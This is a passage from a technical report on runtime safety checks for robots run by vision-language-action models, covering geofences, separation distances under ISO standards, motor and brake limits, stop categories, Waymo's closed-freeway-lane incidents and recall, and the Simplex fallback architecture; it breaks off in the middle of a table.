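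KNOWS is the clearest case of dependence, because its filter relies on the model it supervises to identify which object to ignore. If π0.5 mistook a wine glass for the bowl and reached for it, its attention would be on the glass, and the filter would remove the glass from the list of obstacles. Treating everything as an obstacle when attention is unclear would not help, since attention could be clearly on the wrong object. Park, Zhang and colleagues recorded the attention in 80 episodes without using it for control. Early in the episode, attention on the correct target was usually weaker in runs that later failed, and ranking runs by this attention placed a successful run above a failed one 89% of the time. The filter's information about the target is therefore worst when the model is most likely to be making a mistake. It is unclear how many collisions this would cause, because most of those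 failures may have been harmless.

However, the results with moving obstacles show that independence from the model isn't enough. The fixed filter had perfect information from a source outside the model, but it still failed because that information was out of date. A filter that depended on the model but updated its information at every step did far better.

*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) rejects the demand for independence. It trains a predictor of safety violations for one model, and argues that a predictor independent of the model would be wrong in principle because different models fail in different ways. That is reasonable for a component that estimates how likely this model is to make a mistake. It is less convincing for a component that checks whether a path crosses an obstacle, because the answer is the same whichever model proposed the path. When test conditions fell outside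 the range used for calibration, the median violation rate also rose to 8.7%, above BOKBO's own limit of 5%.

Running a checker as separate software therefore does not make it independent of the model. The useful measure is how often the checker misses hazards that the model also misses, and none of these tests reports it. A sensor that the VLA model does not use would probably lower that rate more than a second vision-language model given the same picture. One such sensor is a depth camera on the far side of the table, which could also add obstacles to the list.

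## Is the action allowed in this place and near these people?

A robot can avoid every object around it and still go somewhere it should not. Suppose a forklift hits a warehouse rack, and the site manager closes the aisle until an engineer has inspected the damage. The aisle floor is empty, the robot's position estimate is accurate and the robot can easily make the motion. A collision check would allow it to enter, but it should stay out while the aisle is closed.

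A space can be free of obstacles and still be off limits to the robot. Sensors can often detect whether a space is free, but people decide whether the robot is allowed to enter it, and a camera image may not show that decision. A VLA model that receives only images and an instruction has no access to a boundary that exists only on a map. Signs, cones and tape make some rules visible, but the robot still has to recognise them. A robot may also be allowed to push through an obstacle, such as a plastic strip curtain, that a plain collision check would treat as a wall.

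The check that Or proposes for permission also takes in the phase of the mission and the operating conditions.

### Who draws the boundary

| Machine | Who sets the rule | Encoding | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | The company that installs it, following safety standards | Limits on joint angles, and planes or boxes that the arm must not cross | A safety controller compares measured joint positions with the limits |
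| Warehouse robot | The site's operator | Polygons on the site map, each with a ban or a speed limit | Software compares the planned path with each polygon |
| Drone | The aviation authority and the drone's operator | Polygons in latitude and longitude, with a lowest and highest altitude | Flight software compares the satellite position with the boundary |
| Driverless car | A regulator, which approves limits that the company proposes | A map of the approved area and a list of conditions | The route planner leaves out other roads, and the car monitors the conditions |

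ISO 10218-2:2025 is the main international standard for installing robot arms. It covers restricted spaces, limits on motion and minimum separation distances, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*. Each safety function, such as limiting the arm's position, also needs a performance level, a grade for how rarely the function may fail dangerously. The sensor maker SICK explains in *More safety for humans and machines* that the previous edition often required level d whatever the robot did, while the new one ties the level to the risk of each application. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure covers failures of the function itself, so a controller can meet it and still enforce a boundary that somebody drew in the wrong place.

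To test whether a point lies inside a polygon, the software draws a line from the point in any direction and counts how often the line crosses the polygon's edge. An odd number means the point is inside. If the authority tests only the robot's present position, it will detect a violation only after it has happened, so it needs to test the whole strip of floor the robot is about to cover, including the width of its load.

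A virtual boundary of this kind, usually called a geofence, also has to allow for the machine's momentum. A drone flying at 10 m/s that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 17.5 m to stop. If its satellite position could be wrong by 5 m, the geofence has to trigger the stop 22.5 m before the boundary, and earlier with a tailwind. If the geofence and the autopilot share a satellite receiver, a false position affects both.

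A driverless car's operating domain describes conditions as well as places. In 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, the state's first permit for tests without a safety driver. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reports that the permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of 65 mph, by day and night, within a marked area. Waymo needs new approval to change the domain. In a later filing with the state's utilities commission, it cites a DMV letter of 21 November 2025 that approved one such change.

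### Margins for position error

A boundary on a map is useful only if the robot knows where it is on that map. Suppose the strip of floor that the warehouse robot plans to cover passes 0.40 m from a closed zone. The authority has a bound of 0.25 m on the robot's position error, and the wheels may stray 0.05 m from the planned path. The rule is

distance to zone ≥ position bound + tracking error

In the worst case the two errors add up to 0.30 m, so the path passes. Later in the shift, workers move a row of pallets that the robot was using as landmarks, and the position bound grows to 0.45 m. The errors could now add up to 0.50 m, so the path fails, although neither it nor the zone has changed. The robot could plan a path at least 0.10 m further from the zone, or take a new position fix that brings the bound down to 0.35 m.

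Sometimes there is no room to move the path. If a robot 0.8 m wide has to pass between two closed zones 1.7 m apart, it has 0.45 m on each side when centered. That is enough with the smaller bound, but with the larger one every path through the passage fails. A larger bound also means a robot standing still near a zone might already be inside it. A rule that refused every motion inside a zone would trap the robot there, so the authority has to allow motions that take it out.

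The boundary's position can also be wrong. If workers painted the line on the floor 0.15 m from where the map has it, that error should be added to the other two. The total is then 0.45 m, and the path that passed with 0.10 m to spare would fail.

The more finely a rule divides up space, the more accurate positioning it needs. Saleh and colleagues sort positioning systems by accuracy into bands from below 10 cm to tens of metres. A car 2.1 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m freeway lane has 0.8 m on either side. With a positioning error of 2 m, it would usually still be clear whether the car was on the freeway, but the error could put the car in the wrong lane.

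A robot can avoid this problem when a boundary is physically marked. Saleh and colleagues distinguish absolute positioning, which places a vehicle on a map, from relative positioning, which measures its distance from things around it. A car needs its absolute position to follow a rule that exists only on the map, but it can stay behind a row of cones using only its position relative to them, provided it recognises what the cones mean.

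### Keeping enough distance from people

People are harder than zones because they move. Speed and separation monitoring is a method for industrial robots that keeps enough distance for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 for robots that work alongside people, gives the required distance as a sum:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person could move towards the robot while the robot reacts and stops. If the system does not measure the person's speed, engineers normally assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.
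- S_r and S_s are the two parts of the robot's stopping distance, before and during braking.
- C is how far a hand or arm could reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's own position.

According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, ISO 10218-2:2025 now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066. IBF lists the permitted types of collaboration as speed and separation monitoring, guiding the robot by hand, and limiting the force of any contact. But ISO (2025) still describes the new standard as a complement to ISO/TS 15066. Designers of real installations should take the exact terms and values from the 2025 text.

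Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1.0 m/s. It takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to brake steadily to a stop. At 1.6 m/s, the person could cover 0.64 m in that time. The arm moves 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking. Adding 0.20 m for a reaching hand, 0.10 m for error in the person's position and 0.02 m for error in the arm's brings the required distance to 1.21 m, more than half of which comes from the person's movement.

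If the person is only 1.0 m away, the authority cannot approve the motion at that speed. But a slower arm stops sooner with the same braking force, which gives the person less time to approach. At 0.5 m/s the required distance falls to 0.81 m, and the highest speed allowed at 1.0 m is about 0.75 m/s. Once the person is within 0.48 m, the arm has to be at rest.

Delay adds a lot to the required distance because both the person and the robot keep moving. If the person detector ran 0.2 s behind, the arm at 1.0 m/s would need another 0.52 m. The calculation also fails if somebody runs. At 3 m/s, a person would cover 1.20 m while the arm reacted and stopped, which is 0.56 m more than the example allows for. The formula applies only to people the sensors have detected, so a site has to set up zones that slow the robot near blind corners, where somebody may be hidden behind a rack.

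### Rules that depend on time, task and company

Many rules apply only under certain conditions. A loading bay might be open to robots until 18:00 and closed to any robot carrying chemicals, with a speed limit of 0.5 m/s when people are present and 1.5 m/s otherwise. To apply such rules, the authority needs the time, the robot's position, task and load, and a count of the people in the bay.

The time check has to cover the whole crossing. If the robot needs 40 seconds to cross a bay that closes at 18:00 and requests entry at 17:59:30, it is allowed to enter but will still be inside when the bay closes. If the robot cannot see part of the bay, it has no evidence that the bay is empty. The lower speed limit is then the safer default, although it will often slow the robot when nobody is there.

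Road traffic has many rules of this kind. A driver may not pass a school bus that has stopped with its stop arm out, even if the road is otherwise clear. In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its arm, as Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. Waymo updated its software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

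A police officer directing traffic can create a rule with a gesture. One of Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. An authority that approves a robot's actions should keep an officer's order in force after the robot loses sight of the officer, until there is evidence that the officer has lifted it.

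Rules can also conflict. The DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for its proposed driverless truck rules notes that police or highway officials may need to send a truck on a detour outside its normal route. The detour can be one that would otherwise be illegal for a vehicle of that size. Applying the strictest rule, though a sensible default, would here leave the truck with nowhere to go. The rule set therefore has to state whose orders take priority, and the authority has to confirm that the order came from them.

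### When the map or the rules are out of date

An outdated rule on the robot causes false blocks if it still bans an aisle the site has reopened, and silent failures if it still allows entry to an aisle the site has closed.

If a site changes its zones four times in an eight-hour shift, at random moments, a robot that last downloaded the rules ten minutes ago has an 8% chance of having missed a change. If it downloaded them one minute ago, the chance is 0.8%. Most changes will concern some other part of the site, but only a check can confirm that. One practical answer is to give every rule set an expiry time, after which the robot may enter only areas that the site never closes. On a site with poor wireless coverage, this will leave some robots idle.

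California adopted a similar requirement for autonomous vehicles in 2026. Emergency officials can send a company an electronic geofence, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that cars already inside must leave and no more may enter. A company whose cars violate the restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended. At 65 mph a car covers about 3.5 km in two minutes, so officials who need an area clear at once would have to draw the boundary well outside it.

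An electronic notice helps only if somebody sends it. Road crews mostly mark closures with signs and cones, and Waymo's record in 2026 suggests that driverless cars don't yet reliably obey them.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo described the first incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in Phoenix in April, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and later recalled all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway trips.

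The company described the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The form's field for the cause is blank.

Those two descriptions point to different faults. One is failing to recognise that a lane is closed, and the other is recognising the closure but entering anyway to escape another hazard. An authority could deal with the second fault by treating a closed lane as a constraint that no other aim can outweigh. But swerving into an empty closed lane might be the only way to avoid a crash, and an absolute ban would rule that out. The ban also wouldn't help if the car had not recognised the cones.

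Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and allow more help from remote staff. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days.

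The problem continued after the remedy. Rivers reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one incident, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this incident to 5 November, which does not fit easily with the three events of 9 November. In another incident, on Highway 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

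On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones where people were working. He said the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The order stands until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving and that the Route 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries.

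The cause of the autumn events is not public. In its statement on the new recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles, Waymo mentions only unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. At the end of November, the company was still working on a fix. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has attributed the events to an outdated map, and the explanation Waymo gave in the summer may not apply to them.

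It is also hard to judge how much the summer's remedy helped. Waymo described 13 events over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet was larger in the autumn, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, we can't tell from these counts whether the rate of events fell.

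Better maps would probably help with some of these cases but not all. The Phoenix closures were scheduled in advance, so the information existed before the cars arrived. The patrol cars on Highway 280 formed a moving boundary, which a car could detect only by recognising what the officers were doing or by receiving a message.

For now, the rule is much coarser. The DMV's order added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had offered them. Waymo had taken a similar step in the spring, when it recalled 3,791 vehicles that might drive onto flooded roads. It tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a full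 remedy, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

A rule that keeps a car off freeways is far easier to enforce than one that keeps it out of closed lanes, because freeways do not move and every map includes them. But the freeway rule also blocks every freeway trip on which the car would have met no closure.

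## What do the machine's own limits add?

A robot's own limits can change during a shift as its motors heat up, its battery drains and its brakes wear, whereas a site's speed limit for an aisle stays the same until somebody changes it.

A feasibility calculation uses a model of the robot to predict what a motion will require, such as the 49 Nm of shoulder torque needed to hold a 5 kg box 1 m from the shoulder. The hardware limit is the torque the shoulder can supply at that moment. Engineers get this limit from a part's rating, a sensor or a test. The machine enforces some limits itself by cutting power to a motor.

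### Ratings, sensors and tests

| Limit | Where the evidence comes from | What a breach can do |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Rated range, and an encoder that measures the joint's angle | The joint hits its end stop, or the arm leaves its permitted space |
| Joint speed | Rated maximum, and the encoder | The arm needs more room to stop and hits harder |
| Joint torque | Ratings of the motor and gearbox, and motor current or a torque sensor | The arm falls behind its path, or the gearbox breaks |
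| Motor temperature | Rating of the insulation, and a sensor in the windings | The insulation fails, or the drive shuts down during a motion |
| Battery reserve | Measured charge, voltage and current | The robot loses power away from its charger or under a load |
| Brake condition | Rated holding torque, and regular tests | A raised load slips, or a moving one stops too late |
| Gripper force | Rated force, and a force sensor or motor current | The gripper drops the object or crushes it |

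A rating describes a part in good condition, so the authority has to correct it for wear. Suppose a two-finger gripper lifts a 1 kg glass jar. Friction at both fingers has to support and accelerate the jar, which requires

2μF ≥ m(g + a)

where F is the force of each finger, μ the coefficient of friction, m the mass and a the upward acceleration. With new rubber pads, μ is 0.4, and lifting at 2 m/s² takes 15 N per finger. If wear reduces μ to 0.3, the same lift takes 20 N. If the jar may crack above 18 N, the worn gripper cannot lift it safely at that rate, but it can still do so at just under 1 m/s².

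A battery's charge reading can also be misleading. Under load, the battery's voltage drops by the current times its internal resistance, which rises with age and cold. At a current of 60 A, a battery that starts at 46 V drops to 43 V if its resistance is 0.05 Ω and to 40 V if its resistance is 0.10 Ω. If the motor drives shut down at 42 V, a robot with the second battery loses power during a lift that a robot with the first can complete, even if both batteries show the same charge.

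Brakes need regular tests because a worn brake may show no sign of wear until the robot relies on it. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a report from Germany's statutory accident insurers, recommends two tests. In the static test, the motor applies 1.3 times the highest torque the load can exert to the closed brake, which must hold its position. A brake that passes this test can still stop a moving load later than it used to, so a dynamic test is also needed. At least once a year, the control system cuts the motor's torque during a movement and measures how far the load travels before the brake stops it.

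The authority can use the dynamic result in its stopping-distance formula. If the warehouse robot's braking weakened from 1.6 to 1.3 m/s², its stopping distance from 1.2 m/s would increase from 0.95 m to 1.05 m.

Emergency stops also wear out the brake. German test rules for one type of emergency brake require it to survive a million operations under a static load but only 2,000 under a moving one. An authority that used such a brake to interrupt ten movements a day would reach 2,000 stops in 200 days.

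### The same command with a hot motor

Suppose the shoulder motor can supply 55 Nm briefly but only 35 Nm continuously, and its windings must stay below 120 °C. The room is at 25 °C. Heat in the windings grows with the square of the torque, so if 35 Nm eventually warms them by 95 °C, 49 Nm would warm them by 95 × (49/35)², or 186 °C. They would settle at 211 °C if nothing intervened. Their temperature after t seconds is

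T(t) = 211 − (211 − T₀)e^(−t/300)

where T₀ is the starting temperature and 300 seconds is a constant that describes how slowly this motor warms up.

The model proposes to hold the 5 kg box out for 60 seconds while a scanner reads its label.

| Temperature at the start | Temperature after 60 s | Time until 120 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 59 °C | 214 s |
| 105 °C | 124 °C | 46 s |

The authority can approve the command when the motor is cold but must refuse it when the motor is hot. The torque equation alone is not enough to separate the two cases, because it gives 49 Nm for both, which is below 55 Nm. A real hot motor would perform slightly worse than the table shows, because the resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree.

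The robot still has options after the refusal. It could rest for half a minute, which would cool the windings to 97 °C, and they would then reach 118 °C by the end of the hold. It could also hold the box 0.7 m from the shoulder, which takes only 34 Nm, a torque the motor could sustain indefinitely.

If the authority approved the original command anyway, a temperature cut-out might switch off the motor after 46 seconds. The arm would still be extended, and the brake would have to hold the box.

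### Safety functions in the motor drive

IEC 61800-5-2, the functional safety standard for variable-speed motor drives, defines that cut-out as a safety function called safe motor temperature. It also defines several others that are useful on a robot.

- Safe torque off prevents the drive from supplying the power that turns the motor. The motor then coasts to a halt, and a raised load can fall unless a brake holds it.
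- Safely limited speed compares the motor's measured speed with a set limit and stops the motor if it goes faster.
- Safely limited position and safely limited torque do the same for position and torque.
- Safe brake control operates an external brake.

Werner and colleagues describe a typical design in which two processors each read their own speed or position sensor and compare results. Either processor can shut off the motor on its own, so a single fault should not disable the safety function.

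Despite their names, most of these functions stop the motor after detecting a breach instead of preventing one. Suppose a fault makes an arm accelerate at 10 m/s² from its speed limit of 0.25 m/s. If a monitor inside the drive takes 0.03 s to cut the torque, the arm reaches 0.55 m/s. With an external monitor that takes 0.1 s, it reaches 1.25 m/s. Position limits have the same problem. If an arm passes its limit at 1 m/s, the drive takes 0.02 s to react, and the arm then coasts steadily to a halt over another 0.3 s, it stops 17 cm past the limit. Engineers therefore have to set the limit at least 17 cm inside the true boundary.

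A fault may also leave the drive unable to brake. The drives Werner and colleagues describe have redundant monitoring but only one power unit. In a fault study at their institute, when a power transistor stopped conducting, the motor lost some or all of its torque, in braking as well as driving. Faults at the control inputs could be more dangerous, because they might start the motor unexpectedly, accelerate it or abort its braking.

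Even with safe torque off, a motor can move slightly if two particular faults occur at once. It can jerk by up to 180° divided by its number of pole pairs. With four pole pairs and a 100:1 gearbox, the joint turns by up to 0.45°, which moves a gripper 0.8 m from the joint by about 6 mm. That would rarely matter, but Werner and colleagues warn that even a minor movement could injure somebody clamping a milling tool by hand.

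### What a performance level promises

ISO 13849-1, the general standard for machine safety controls, defines the performance levels. A dangerous failure is one that could leave people unprotected. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 robots that each run for 4,000 hours a year and have one safety function with the highest dangerous failure rate its level allows.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failures a year among 1,000 robots |
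|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 400 |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 40 |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 |

A failed speed monitor leads to an injury only if the robot also moves too fast near somebody before a test reveals the fault. Frequent tests shorten the time a fault can go undetected. Where testing redundant parts would disrupt the machine's work, the drive standard accepts one test a year for level d. For level e, it calls for one every three months or every day, depending on the design.

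The figure is an average over many machines and does not predict when a particular robot will fail. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains that the current edition changed the term from "probability" to "average frequency" of dangerous failure per hour.

Failure rates also add up. Werner and colleagues note that as many as 20 hazardous movements may threaten a person at one spot. If the function guarding each movement has a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only level c. ISO 13849-1 now lets engineers assess each hazard separately, which makes the required level easier to reach but does not reduce the person's total risk.

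The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, sets a default level for each function, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. An emergency stop needs level c, while a protective stop and the reduced-speed function (at most 250 mm/s) need level d. Designers can depart from these defaults if they do a fuller risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard form a new Class I, for which level b is usually enough.

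In the European Union, ISO 10218:2025 became a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, so a machine built to it is legally presumed to meet the safety requirements the standard covers. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) also repeals the whole list of harmonised standards from 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive. The repeal affects the legal presumption but leaves the engineering content of the standards unchanged. ISO 13849-1:2023 gained its harmonised status in May 2024. IBF Solutions gives May 2027 as the date when the 2015 edition loses that status, but the repeal comes first. The latest edition of IEC 61800-5-2 is still IEC (2016).

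### How hard may a robot touch somebody?

A robot that works without a fence may touch people, so ISO 10218-2:2025 limits the force and pressure of contact. IBF Solutions explains that the standard distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it, because a person who isn't clamped can move away.

Force and pressure need separate limits. A push of 100 N through a 10 cm² padded surface exerts 10 N/cm². The same push through the 0.25 cm² corner of a metal part exerts 400 N/cm². A robot that picks up a sharper workpiece can therefore exceed a pressure limit even though its motors push no harder.

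In a brief collision, the force depends on speed and mass. If engineers treat the body part as a spring, the peak force is

F = v√(kM), with 1/M = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

where v is the speed of impact and k the stiffness of the body part. Suppose k is 25,000 N/m, and the moving masses are 10 kg for the arm and 40 kg for the body. At 0.5 m/s the peak force is 224 N. If the arm also carries the 5 kg box, the force rises to 261 N. With a limit of 240 N, the empty arm could move at 0.5 m/s, but the loaded arm would have to slow to 0.46 m/s. The authority therefore needs to include what the arm is carrying when it calculates the permitted speed.

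When the arm clamps somebody, the motor's torque matters more. If the shoulder can exert 20 Nm beyond what it needs to support the arm, the arm can press with 20 N at a point 1 m from the joint, but with 100 N at 0.2 m. A fixed torque limit therefore allows very different forces along the arm, and a check only at the gripper would miss the much larger force on a hand trapped near the shoulder.

### Are certified limits enough?

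There is a good case for relying on these limits and leaving out the runtime authority. Any motion a model proposes has to go through the motors, so a limit there applies regardless of why the model proposed it, much as the real arm's controller kept the joints within their limits when a camera froze. The limit functions are simple enough for engineers to estimate how often they will fail, which nobody can yet do convincingly for a VLA model or a learned failure detector. DGUV notes that ISO 13849-1:2023 contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. For a light arm that moves slowly over a bench and handles plastic cups, an authority might block safe actions more often than it prevents harmful ones.

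The machine's own limits help less where the danger depends on the task or the place. The warehouse robot can hit the unmapped crate at normal speed and torque, and a low-level controller may accept the command, as Or points out. A speed limit does not stop a robot from entering a closed aisle or pouring boiling water over somebody's hand, which an arm can do at well below 250 mm/s. Werner and colleagues give no speed that is safe for every machine, because the safe speed depends on the application.

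Certified functions may also act too late. The temperature cut-out would have left the hot arm holding a box in the air, whereas an authority could have refused the lift before it began. Most of these functions also respond to a fault by removing power, on the assumption that an unpowered machine is safe. That is usually true of a lathe, but not of a robot holding something heavy above a person.

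Real accidents provide little evidence either way. None of the incidents in Or's review depended on a motor, brake or contact-force limit, so the review doesn't show how often such limits fail in robots run by learned models. The institute's fault study is better evidence of what can go wrong inside a drive, but it does not show how often those faults injure anyone.

### Reading the limits without loosening them

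A runtime authority should use whichever limit is strictest at the time:

permitted speed = min(rated, live, certified, site)

Suppose the warehouse robot's rated speed is 2.0 m/s, its drive enforces a maximum of 1.5 m/s and the aisle's limit is 1.3 m/s. Its worn brakes and 0.95 m of clear floor allow only 1.1 m/s, so that is the permitted speed. If the brake reading is missing, the authority should assume the weakest braking the robot could plausibly have.

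It also makes sense to plan slightly below the certified limit so that ordinary variation in speed does not trigger a stop. Frequent stops tempt people to bypass the safety function, and ISO 13849-1:2023 requires designers to minimise that temptation.

The authority must not be able to raise a certified limit, because the limit matters most when the authority is wrong. If an authority relying on an old map could also raise the speed limit, one error would defeat both protections. The rules in ISO 13849-1:2023 for setting safety parameters by software cover manual changes by authorised people. According to DGUV, they do not cover automated changes. The standard does not ban automated changes, but a manufacturer could not use those rules to justify them.

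An authority could also loosen a limit by switching the machine's mode, without changing any number. Many machines have a set-up mode that turns some protections off and others on, such as a lower speed limit while a guard is open. If the authority could switch the machine back to automatic mode while somebody was inside the guard, the lower limit would no longer apply. ISO 13849-1:2023 therefore treats mode selection as a safety function when it enables or disables other safety functions.

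Tightening a limit carries less risk. The authority could trigger a lower speed limit in the drive when somebody approaches, but only the safety controller should be able to lift it. If that person's safety depends on the lower limit, the sensor and logic that trigger it must also meet the required performance level. An uncertified authority can then be an additional trigger, but not the only one.

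## What should the robot do when an action is refused?

When an action is refused, the robot's fallback is also a physical action, with its own requirements and dangers. An arm may already be holding a box when the authority blocks its next movement, and a drone in flight has to keep its rotors turning whatever the decision.

| Fallback | What it needs | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | Power, and motors that can carry the load | The motors overheat, or the robot blocks an exit |
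| Stop under control | Working brakes and enough clear space | Something behind runs into the robot |
| Cut the power | A posture that is stable without power | The robot falls or drops its load |
| Retreat | Recent evidence that the way back is clear | The robot backs into somebody |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A state from which that controller can recover | The switch comes too late |
| Ask a person | Somebody free to answer, and a safe way to wait | Many robots ask at once and all of them wait |

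If a safety filter can make a small correction to the command, the robot may not need any of these.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the motor maker JVL describes in a product manual.

- In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to its motors at once. This is an uncontrolled stop.
- In a category 1 stop, the machine uses its motors to come to a halt and then cuts the power.
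- In a category 2 stop, the machine comes to a halt in the same way but leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop can take a robot arm off its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. A collision check of the planned path therefore covers a category 1 stop, but a category 0 stop could still swing the elbow into a shelf.

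Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns that people should stay out of the working area while a machine without automatic brakes coasts to a halt. At 1.2 m/s, the warehouse robot rolls 2.4 m before stopping if friction alone slows it at 0.3 m/s², compared with 0.45 m under braking.

A category 2 stop keeps the load in the air, but only for as long as the motors can hold it. The robot whose hot shoulder motor could hold a 5 kg box for 46 seconds would need a second fallback within that time, such as putting the box down.

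An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and a risk assessment of the machine determines which. JVL adds that an emergency stop must override all other functions in all modes, so a runtime authority must never be able to delay or cancel it.

### When cutting the power makes things worse

Both kinds of emergency stop end with the power off, and a walking robot cannot stay upright without it. If a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, and anybody within 1.7 m may be hit. A category 1 stop could give the robot time to kneel first, but only if its motors and balance controller still work.

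A drone uses energy to hover. Suppose its battery has four minutes of flight left, the trip home takes two and a half minutes and landing takes half a minute. It can hover for one minute while somebody considers its request. Then it has to set off home, even without an answer, because if it waits any longer it can only land nearby.

An arm's brakes can hold the arm up without power, but a suction or electromagnetic gripper may drop its load. A box that falls 1.5 m lands at 5.4 m/s. A spring-closed gripper would keep hold of the box, but could also keep a person's hand trapped.

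ISO's safety standard for robots that must balance, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. When ISO considered the proposal for it, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excluded such robots, the industrial robot standards did not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 did not apply to industrial sites. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a walking robot in a home or a shop would fall outside it.

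### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk does not have to be the lowest possible, and J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

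The driverless taxi company Cruise had five levels of "degraded states" that led to such a condition in different ways. Cruise (2024) described them in filings with California's utilities commission.

| State | Condition of the car | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A harmless fault | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and return to the depot |
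| DS3 | A fault that puts the driving task at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The ladder is sensible because the fallback requires less of the car as the car becomes less capable. But it takes into account only the car's condition, and in some places pulling over is dangerous even for a car in perfect working order.

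### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture is the best-known form of run-time assurance, in which a monitor supervises a controller that nobody has been able to verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller, a simple safe controller and the monitor. The architecture could work as follows on a robot with a VLA model.

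1. The model proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where the robot could be by the time of the next check if it carries out that command.
3. If the backup could still bring the robot to safety from all of those states, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over until the monitor judges it safe to return control.

The backup can be less capable than the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A backup for the warehouse robot may only be able to brake, which makes it much easier to verify than a model that can find a pallet.

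#### The last safe moment

Suppose the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s towards a parked truck. Its backup slows it at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.45 m to stop, plus 0.06 m for the 0.05 s delay before the brakes act, for a total of 0.51 m. The monitor checks the gap ten times a second, and the robot covers 0.12 m between checks.

It is tempting to set the switch at 0.51 m, but that is too late. The table follows the robot through four checks.

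| Gap at the check | Switch below 0.51 m | Switch below 0.63 m |
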